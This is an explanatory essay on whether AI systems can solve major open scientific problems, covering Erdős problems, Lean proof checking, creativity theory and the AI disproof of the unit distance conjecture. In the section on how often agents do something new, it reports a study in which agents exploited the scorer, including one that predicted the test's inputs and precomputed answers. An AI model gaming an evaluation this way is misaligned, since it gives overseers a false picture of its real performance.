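# Can AI systems solve major new scientific problems, and how do they compare with human experts?

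## What is the claim, and what is the usual reply?

People have long said that artificial intelligence (AI) can pass examinations but cannot solve a major problem that nobody has solved before. The usual reply is that most human experts cannot either, since whole fields have worked on the same questions for decades without answering them. Both remarks date from a time when AI systems had made few discoveries, and both need closer examination now that the systems have made many.

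### Background

An open problem is a question that specialists have stated precisely and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of them. One is whether 4/n, for every whole number n from 2 upward, equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. A schoolchild can understand the question, but it was still open in January 2026, according to The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*. Stating a problem precisely can be difficult. AI tools solved another Erdős problem that month, and the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that specialists had only just agreed on what the question was. An open problem is a major one if many specialists would count its answer as an important advance. Most are much less important than the standard example, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the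 prime numbers are distributed.

A proof counts as a solution only after other specialists have read it, looked for gaps, and come to rely on it. Tao (2026) observes in *Math 2.0* that mathematicians differ over which mathematics is interesting but broadly agree on what a correct and complete proof is. But nobody can personally check everything they build on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". After Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, he still had to convince the world that his proof was right, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recalls. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin then checked it with the software Lean and made only minor corrections, according to slides from Lean's developers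 (2026).

Recognising that a result matters can take far longer than checking it. Évariste Galois's work on equations gave rise to group theory, but his papers were rejected, partly because they were incoherent and incomplete. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson estimated that many people worked through Galois's idea over about a hundred years before mathematicians agreed it was a good one.

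The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values, that learns patterns from text and then generates text. Companies now add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems by trial and error and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Models trained this way can spend hours on one problem. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code and search, and several agents can share a job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that in September 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, took eleven days to write 13 million lines of code that set out a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who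 leads a human effort to write such a computer-checkable proof, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file. Users can list the axioms behind a theorem. Three standard ones are harmless, but "sorryAx" means that somebody skipped a step. Lean cannot establish whether a proved statement "is the intended statement", in the words of the Lean reference manual. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could name a complicated formula TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the real hypothesis. So a person still has to read the statement, though the maintainers of Lean's mathematical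 library have already checked its versions of some famous conjectures.

Lean, like any software, can have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits found one, since patched, that let a bogus proof show up as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, Lean's manual recommends the strictest procedure, which runs the proof through several independently written kernels. Passing this check is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether anyone had proved it before or whether it is important.

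### Four versions of the claim

"AI can't solve new major problems" can mean any of these:

1. *Not yet*: AI has not so far solved a major new problem.
2. *Cannot*: AI is unable to do so in principle.
3. *Only minor*: AI solves new problems, but only small ones.
4. *Only with help*: AI succeeds only when people do an essential part of the work.

The same person often slides between them, but different evidence bears on each.

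In early 2025, it was hard to dispute that AI systems had not yet solved a major new scientific problem. Dwarkesh Patel had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. An economist who reprinted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and we just hadn't asked them. By February 2025 the economist was less sure, and reported that Patel had heard no good answers.

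Around the same time Cole Wyeth, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, put it more bluntly: language models "have never done anything important". Abram Demski opened a thread asking for counterexamples, meaning insights that helped a real project and appeared nowhere in the training data. Participants agreed on very little. One offered FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs, but conceded that the problem it solved wasn't hugely important. A few of those programs built a record-size "cap set" (a set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line). Others brought up an AI research assistant from Google that had arrived at a biology team's unpublished hypothesis. Sceptics answered that it had produced five hypotheses, and that the team had given it a related finding of their own to start from. Someone complained that any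 example can be argued against. Wyeth did commit to a standard, saying that "proving any open conjecture in mathematics which was not constructed for the purpose" would count.

The "not yet" version is out of date as a description of the record. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the first result listed for that month in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

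Patel had given it up before either result. In May an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. To Patel, this looked like the sort of discovery he had been asking for, and he admitted on 30 June that he was "totally moving the goalpost". His new test was whether AI could pose interesting problems or invent new kinds of mathematical object.

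Wyeth changed his mind more slowly. In 2025 he still thought the models' mathematical discoveries were rare and mostly came from trying a great many combinations. He later granted that "the writing is on the wall", but noted that convincing original insights were still missing. In 2026, after losing a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the length of tasks that AI can complete, Wyeth wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. That concession is about the general pace of AI, so it is less relevant to discovery than Patel's.

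The claim that AI systems cannot solve major new problems is much bolder, and careful statements of it are scarce. In *Novel ideas and LLMs*, written when GPT-4 was his preferred model, the blogger Erik Gahner took it as an axiom that language models "by definition, cannot provide novel ideas". If a model could come up with an idea, he did not consider it novel. He acknowledged that this is a "no true Scotsman" move. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fail his test once a model had produced it, so the axiom defines how Gahner uses the word "novel" but doesn't show what models can do. The software writer Jon Udell, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), made a milder claim, which was a prediction rather than a definition. He thought truly novel ideas were very rare and did not expect models to produce them, but he added that most creative work recombines what people already know, so he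 did not expect much novelty from humans either.

The "cannot" version of the claim assumes that a model is a store of other people's knowledge. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) framed the whole dispute as intelligence against a repository. The best-known essay making this argument is *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025) by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. "We're currently building very obedient students, not revolutionaries," he wrote. He had noticed that the hardest AI tests consist of questions with known, closed answers, like the exams at which he had excelled. He contrasted this with Copernicus, who went against everything in the textbooks of his day, which Wolf jokingly called "all his training dataset".

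Wolf's claim is weaker than "AI cannot", because he was describing models as companies then trained them and left room for a change in training that would reward them for doubting what they had learned. He also expected AI to find, fairly soon, a formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said in advance that he wouldn't count it as a paradigm shift, so the theorems of 2026 don't refute him. His complaint was about models' ability to come up with the question in the first place. He compared this to inventing the game of Go, as opposed to playing it well, both then and in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported that June.

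As late as January 2026, several mathematicians judged AI's contributions to mathematics to be only minor. An AI solution to an Erdős problem that month reminded Tao of "a really clever student who has memorised everything for the test". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the Erdős problems, called it "not a very high-level piece of research", though he would have told a graduate student with the same proof to send it to a journal. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the research group Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were at about the level of a middling or easy question in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

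This version was soon out of date. In March 2025 Litt had bet, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025 at a comparable cost. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), posted on Marginal Revolution in February, quotes a statement in which he wrote that he now expected to lose. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in mid-January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the forecaster thought the prediction had failed, but after a closer look found the case "a bit more ambiguous".

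By October, Tao was writing that anyone with enough computing power and access to the best models could solve many open problems that people had thought difficult. He also wrote that most problems at the frontier were still unsolved, even after massive spending on computation. "Only minor" therefore holds only as a claim about the proportion of problems solved. The gains also vary by field. METR (2026) reviewed public data in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematical results and no dramatic change in optimisations.

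Another way to keep the claim is to redefine "major". Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs were always "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. On this view, a problem's difficulty hardly matters, and the value of an AI proof depends on what people come to understand through it.

The reply that AI systems succeed only with help has held up best. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory whom people in the LessWrong thread had cited as an enthusiast, told the New York Times in January 2026 that a model's suggestion "is not a discovery. It is a proposal." He said it might let him run five experiments instead of fifty, but someone with deep expertise had to keep prompting the system and sort the interesting output from the rest. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already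 Fly* raised a related doubt about the unit distance result, saying that readers did not know whether OpenAI had rewritten the prompt many times or specialised the model for the task. Even in November, after the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, Carl Franzen wrote in VentureBeat that people "still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and have to make sense of the output.

Tao, however, has observed that the person typing the prompt increasingly often needs no special expertise. AI help also comes in degrees. A commenter in Demski's thread pointed out early on that if people credit every joint insight wholly to the human until a model can do the entire job, that change will look like a sudden leap, even though the model's share of the work will have been growing for years.

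### The reply

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (April 2025), Patel brought up his question about the missing discoveries, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the bluntest version of the reply: "Humans also can't do this." His example was etymology. English speakers know the words *happy*, *hapless*, *happen* and *perhaps*, but almost none of them notice that the words share a root related to luck until they read it in a dictionary. The connection looks obvious once somebody has drawn it, but it is hard to find among all the possible pairs of words, most of which are unrelated, and having every word in memory doesn't help much.

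Alexander's argument can be made tighter. If failing to solve a major open problem shows that an AI lacks the ability to make discoveries, it must show the same about people. Generations of number theorists failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody concludes that they were incapable of original work. So either most experts also lack the ability to make discoveries, or failing on such problems does not show that AI lacks it. In his essay, Wolf describes lacking this ability himself. He had been a straight-A student, but when he began a PhD he found he was "a pretty average, underwhelming, mediocre researcher", unable to invent anything that was not already in a book, except for useless variations.

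This reply addresses only the inference from "AI has not yet solved a major problem" to "AI cannot solve one". It never refuted the "not yet" claim itself, because if AI had solved no major problem, the failures of human experts did not change that. It doesn't address the other two versions of the claim either. One could make similar replies to them (most published research is minor, and most researchers rely on colleagues), but each would need its own evidence.

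Patel did not accept this reply, because some humans do make such connections. He cited David Anthony, who noticed that languages across India and Europe share their words for *wheel*, *cart* and *horse*. These technologies are only about 6,000 years old, so the languages must go back to a common group of speakers, and about a decade later genetic evidence pointed to one. Alexander answered that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the problem for years and probably also got lucky. That is a fair defence of a single researcher who never gets lucky, but a weaker defence of a technology with many users. The essayist Gwern, taking up Patel's question, agreed that breakthroughs are extremely rare by definition, but pointed out that tens of millions of people had by then made serious use of language models.

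Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, had a different explanation for the lack of discoveries. He said that training on text does little to reward a model for noticing connections that nobody has written down, and he doubted that anyone had seriously tried to train for it. If he was right, the failures of early 2025 resulted from how companies had trained their models up to then, and different training could fix them.

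## What counts as a new solution?

A solution can be new to the person who finds it even if someone else found it first. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Boden therefore distinguishes two kinds of creativity. P-creativity (P for "psychological") means having a surprising and valuable idea that is new to the person who has it. H-creativity (H for "historical") also requires that nobody, so far as we know, has had the idea before.

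Solving an open problem requires an answer that no one has found before. But an answer only has to be new to the solver to show what the solver can do. A student who works out a theorem without having seen it shows much the same ability as the person who first published it.

It is hard to be sure that a language model has not already seen the solution to a problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tried to make sure of this. He picked a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper asks how large the step size can be if no improvement may be bigger than the one before. The answer depends on L, which measures how quickly the slope can change. The paper's first version proved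 that every step size up to 1/L works and that step sizes above 1.75/L can fail. Its second version closed the gap by proving that every step size up to 1.75/L works.

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version of the paper and asked for a better bound. The model proved a bound of 1.5/L in seventeen and a half minutes, and he thought the same work would have taken most experts a few days. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, the record of the model's reasoning contained no web search, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version. The result was therefore new to the model, although a stronger bound was already known.

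Boden would give the girl less credit if an adult had been discussing related topics with her and had slipped in some of the key ideas. The physicist Alex Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro similar help. When he first asked it for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, it wrongly answered that there were none. He then had a fresh copy solve the easier case of flat space, after which it found the symmetries he had recently worked out himself.

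Boden also sorts new ideas by how people arrive at them:

- *Combining* means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Shaking ideas together like marbles in a bag is not enough, because the combination needs a point.
- *Exploring* means finding out what an established style of thinking allows. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along.
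- *Transforming* means changing the map. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and so opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

Boden (2009) writes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that even the most original professionals mostly explore within existing rules. She adds that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming the rules, since any change to them, however trivial, makes something newly possible.

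### A ladder of novelty

These distinctions suggest a ladder with five rungs.

1. *Retrieval.* The answer already exists. In January 2026 an AI system proved Erdős Problem 397, which turned out to be a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's Mathematical Olympiad team, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The model may have worked out the proof for itself, but the answer was not new to the world.
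2. *Routine application of a known method.* Nobody has answered the question, but a specialist's usual tools are enough. An example is Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved the same month. This was the solution that reminded Tao of a clever student. He told the New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that its methods were widely known.
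3. *Unexpected combination of known methods.* The tools exist, but hardly anyone would have thought of using them together on this problem. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture belongs here.
4. *New method.* The solver makes a tool that did not exist, and other people can reuse it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz did this when they almost completely solved another Erdős problem, on how few different distances n points can determine.
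5. *New concept.* The solver introduces an idea that lets people ask questions they could not ask before, like Kekulé's ring.

The ladder ranks the ideas in a solution, not the importance of the problem. The answer may already be known. For example, Liu reports that Pharos, a system of agents running on GPT-6 Astra, took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved.

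The unit distance result is the most instructive case because it lies close to the border between a combination and a new method. Erdős started from a square grid of points. If each point stands for a complex number a + bi, with a and b whole numbers, counting equal distances becomes a problem in arithmetic. When a whole number m is a sum of two squares in many different ways, many pairs of grid points are exactly √m apart, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √m makes those distances 1. For n points, the number of unit distances grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n increases.

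OpenAI's model replaced the numbers a + bi with the "integers" of larger and larger number systems, called number fields. These integers form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of the lattice onto the plane gives the points. The exponent now stays above 1. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture.

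Most of the parts were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to find special elements of a number field, and work by Golod and Shafarevich supplied the infinite towers of fields. One new idea was to let the number fields grow without limit. In his contribution to the *Remarks*, Thomas Bloom lists four things a human discoverer would have needed, which few people had in combination: serious time on the problem, a willingness to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, faith that Erdős's grid was worth generalising to other number fields, and a good knowledge of class field theory, the relevant branch of number theory.

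That sounds like an unexpected combination, but Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because its method is novel. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. Since other people can reuse the combination, it is becoming a method.

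### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Finding an existing solution can be mistaken for discovering a new one. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had retrieved solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* records that Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that they had all been open for decades.

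Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025)). GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

Bubeck and colleagues explained the following month that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had gone through every problem listed as open and asked GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. They had not asked it for a proof. GPT-5 had supplied references, which Sawhney and Sellke found generally accurate and easy to verify, so it was unfair of Olson (2025) to write, in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". The error arose when Weil described problems that were "listed as open" as "previously unsolved".

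Reading the model's answers before announcing them would have caught the mistake, since each one pointed to a published paper. Asking Bloom what "open" meant would also have caught it.

A proof that comes without a reference needs a different check. Before telling anyone about the result, it is worth asking a model in a fresh session whether it is already known, which takes little effort. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes. GPT-5 first gave them several faulty arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that didn't exist, and then an elegant and correct proof of half of the answer. They found the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result almost three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a fresh session,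 it named Alon's paper.

Bloom, Tao and others now post failed searches of this kind on the problems' web pages. Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that the answer is probably not in print. It is soft because old answers can be very hard to find. The solution to Problem 1043 appears in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general result in different terminology and never mentions Erdős.

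After October, people continued to mistake already solved problems for new AI solutions. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that a language model had autonomously solved Problem 333, which he believed was the first such case. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, Quanta Magazine reports. A Google DeepMind team that went through 700 supposedly open problems solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 24 Erdős problems that AI solved without significant human involvement and for which comparable published work was found only afterwards.

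Finding an existing solution in the literature is still useful. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on Problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students before he discovered that someone had solved it in 1976, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 others cite, so checking them all by hand would take a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt, from a screenshot. Bloom said he would never have found one of the papers, which was in German, on his own.

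Even the border between retrieval and routine application is not sharp, because the search sometimes involves a little mathematics. In Problem 750, which is about networks, Erdős asked for a large set of points with no links between them. GPT-5 found a theorem that guarantees a large subnetwork whose points split into two groups, with no links inside either group. It then pointed out that the larger group is the kind of set Erdős wanted, an easy step but one no search engine would have supplied.

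### How often do AI agents do something new?

Famous results cannot show how common new ideas are in AI systems' ordinary work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied this in research and engineering on AI itself. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a text-search program or choosing training data for a small language model. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor program, a time limit of two to twelve hours, and an automatic scorer. Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the best of the three attempts, which left 252 solutions.

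Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight categories, based on the code changes and the agents' own records of their work. The researchers reviewed by hand every solution it labelled novel, and kept the label only where the central idea clearly went beyond the established approaches to that task.

| Type of solution | Number | Share of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked several known techniques | 111 | 44.0% |
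| Exploited the evaluation | 16 | 6.3% |
| Novel approach, after manual review | 3 | 1.2% |
| All other categories, such as tuning settings or swapping in one textbook algorithm | 122 | 48.4% |

Agents exploited the scorer more than five times as often as they found a novel approach. One task was to compute, as fast as possible, how many single-character edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs. An agent running Claude worked out how the scorer generated its supposedly random pairs, calculated all the answers during the warm-up, and looked them up during the timed run. Few people would have thought of that, but Boden's definition also requires an idea to be valuable, and this one is useless outside the test.

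The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which had the highest scores overall. LongCat had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few of the bits that store its values as possible. The standard approach uses gradients to estimate which bits matter most. LongCat instead chose a few bits in the layers that rescale the network's signals, where a small change severely disrupts all the later layers. Kimi had to predict the next frame of a video, and did this by estimating how things move and warping the previous frame to match. GLM built a circuit for comparing numbers that needs no auxiliary bits. Li and colleagues note that all three solutions use familiar components in ways that standard approaches do not suggest. Even these three therefore rank only as unexpected combinations on the ladder, and the study found no new method of the kind that Guth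 and Katz produced.

The 1.2% figure is probably too low, even for these tasks. The researchers told Claude to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, and they checked by hand only the solutions it called novel, so they would not have caught any new ideas it missed. They also kept only the highest-scoring of three attempts, which discarded any original idea that scored lower than a conventional one.

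A bigger problem is that the tasks gave agents little reason to be original. The scorer rewarded speed or accuracy, and well-known techniques were often enough for a high score. A human engineer with eight hours and the same scorer would probably use them too. But Li and colleagues did not classify any human solutions, so we can't say whether 1.2% is low by human standards. They warn that their findings on novelty may not extend to more open-ended scientific discovery. They finished testing on 10 July 2026, and companies have since released stronger models.

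### Does AI "only recombine"?

The most common way to play down AI solutions is to say that a model only recombines what people have already written. Liu reports that some mathematicians say AI can never leave the "convex hull" of its training data, meaning the smallest region that contains a set of points and everything in between. But nobody has said how to tell whether a proof lies "in between" two others, so it is hard to see what result would count against this claim.

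The objection that OpenAI's model carried a known tool into a new subject would also disqualify work by human mathematicians. The towers of number fields in the unit distance proof had already been used in other subjects. Alon and colleagues mention that Lenstra used them to construct error-correcting codes, and that Venkatesh used infinite sequences of number fields to pack spheres.

Guth and Katz's proof is a harder test, because mathematicians celebrate it for its originality, but it too has known ingredients. György Elekes and Micha Sharir had already translated the problem into one about curves that cross in three-dimensional space. Guth and Katz then used polynomials, which other mathematicians had recently applied to a related question, and an old theorem from topology about cutting several sets in half at once. They combined these into a new way of dividing a set of points evenly,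 using the surface defined by a polynomial. Their proof easily counts as new if it only has to produce a new tool, but not if it has to be free of borrowed parts, a standard that almost no proof would meet.

The computer scientist Seymour Papert used to warn against the "superhuman human fallacy", which Boden explains as dismissing AI because it can't match the best human thinking, even though most people can't either. People who say that AI "only recombines" often hold it to a still higher standard that even the best mathematicians don't meet.

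In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for a computer. Programs could produce endless combinations, but they lacked the knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones. Language models now have that knowledge, and in mathematics, checking whether a proof holds up helps with the selection. Combining ideas has become one of the things they do best. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's model resolved an open question connected with Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible. The model turned a question about separate vectors into one about continuous distributions on a sphere, which let it use theorems from a different field.

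The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the *Remarks*, suggests a way to make the objection precise. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints to reconstruct a proof, and then takes time t to do it. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possible sequences, so 2^k + t is a rough measure of the proof's difficulty, though surprising hints should count for more.

For the unit distance problem, the hint "look for a counterexample" is only a single bit of information, but it is a useful one because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove it. An expert might then need only a hint to generalise Erdős's grid and another, which Gowers got from the mathematician Will Sawin, to try number fields of increasing degree. This sequence of hints seems fairly short to Gowers. He suspects, though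 he admits to "speculating wildly", that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer one, because it contains several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

The remaining objection is therefore one of degree. On Gowers's account, the AI proofs known in May 2026 needed fewer surprising steps than the best human ones. This is weaker evidence for human experts than it may seem, because, as he points out, people also find it very hard to discover proofs that need many hints. He did not expect the gap to last, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss afterwards as easier than they had looked. Whether AI can introduce new concepts is a separate question, since a model could find very difficult proofs without introducing any.

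Another, narrower concern is where a solution's ideas came from. Liu notes that after OpenAI released AI solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. If they are right, part of what looked like discovery was closer to retrieval, and no literature search could have found the source. Benchmark designers can try to keep the answers away from a model, but outsiders reading an announcement usually cannot tell what the model had seen.

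The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the obvious test of Gowers's bet. But it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, so working out how many hints an expert would have needed is itself a research project.

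## Were the problems hard, or only neglected?

When companies announce that an AI has solved a problem, they usually mention how long it had been open. In August 2026 OpenAI presented ten results and stressed that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). A problem can stay open that long because it is hard or because nobody is working on it.

A problem can be important without being difficult. It is difficult only if capable people who work on it seriously still need a lot of time or new ideas to solve it, and neglected if few such people have tried. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its importance, difficulty or neglect.

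Erdős's Problems 1102 and 1 both stayed open for more than forty years, but for quite different reasons. Erdős posed Problem 1102, about whole numbers with no repeated prime factors, in 1981. Quanta Magazine reports that Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, took it up in autumn 2025 and made progress within weeks, without AI. Probably few people had seriously tried it before. Problem 1 asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two selections from them may have the same sum. Erdős raised it in 1931 and, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He and later mathematicians improved the bounds but could not settle the question.

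### The Erdős problems

Bloom started his website in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, because he had trouble tracking which ones people had solved. He suspected that many of the obscure ones would be easy to solve with modern methods, leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", about five or six a month. Some of those changes only recorded an old proof that somebody had rediscovered. People then began to use AI on the list, and Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through better literature searches. Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. By August 2026, 652 out of 1,217 were open, so the number of solved problems had risen from 420 to 565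 in about ten months.

Other things had changed besides AI. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, and amateurs and professionals started working on the problems together. The list was also growing, and some of the new entries may have been solved before he added them.

A wiki that Tao started tracks AI's contributions. *From Solvers to Research* reports that by mid-2026 the wiki had about 60 entries in which the human involvement was "non-significant" and nobody had found comparable earlier work, and well over 100 for collaborations between people and AI. It also warns that an obscure problem is not necessarily difficult. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Early in 2026 the news site The Decoder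 described a database of AI attempts on the problems, in which only one or two per cent succeeded, mostly on the easier ones.

Neglect is a good explanation for most of the list. Bloom makes an exception for three problems, numbers 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

### The unit distance problem

When Erdős posed the problem in 1946, he proved that n points in the plane have at most about n^(3/2) pairs exactly one unit apart, using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, and nobody has lowered it since. Nobody had improved on the lower bound from Erdős's square grid either. In the 1990s Erdős was offering $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjecture that the grid was essentially the best possible.

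This problem was not neglected. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had heard Erdős mention it in many lectures, believes that "every mathematician working in Combinatorial Geometry thought about this problem". On 16 April 2026, Bloom put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems. He wrote the list because people were starting to assume that all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and OpenAI announced its counterexample to this one on 20 May.

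Erdős's grid is made up of numbers a + bi. Among these numbers, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero. Adding that number to any point gives another point one unit away, so primes that factor like this produce unit distances. Erdős got more unit distances by using more primes within the same number system. Arul Shankar points out in the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues that the AI proof instead fixes the primes and enlarges the number system.

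The simplified version of the proof needs only a single prime, such as 101, which splits into f pairs of factors in a number system of degree 2f. One can choose from each pair separately, so the number of elements of length 1 grows exponentially with f, as does the number of points. If there are at most A^f points and at least B^f/2 unit distances, with B larger than A, then for large f the exponent is close to log B / log A, which is above 1 by a fixed amount. Golod and Shafarevich's towers prevent the points from spreading out too much as f increases, which is the difficult part. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin has since shown that the exponent can be 1.014, so the true value lies between that and 4/3.

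At least one strong mathematician had come close. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal two months later, had briefly looked for a counterexample built from number fields of bounded degree, at the suggestion of Boris Alexeev. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Sawin explains that the idea looked so unpromising because the best bound from any fixed number field is exactly Erdős's old one. That calculation gives no reason to expect a sequence of larger and larger fields to do better.

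Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the mathematicians who contributed to the *Remarks* would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they did on the AI proof. But she adds that nobody had a reason to bring them together. The problem had plenty of attention, but hardly any of it went to disproving the conjecture with number theory. Her scenario also gives the group two of the things people had been missing, because asking number theorists for a counterexample tells them that the conjecture is probably false and that number theory is the right tool.

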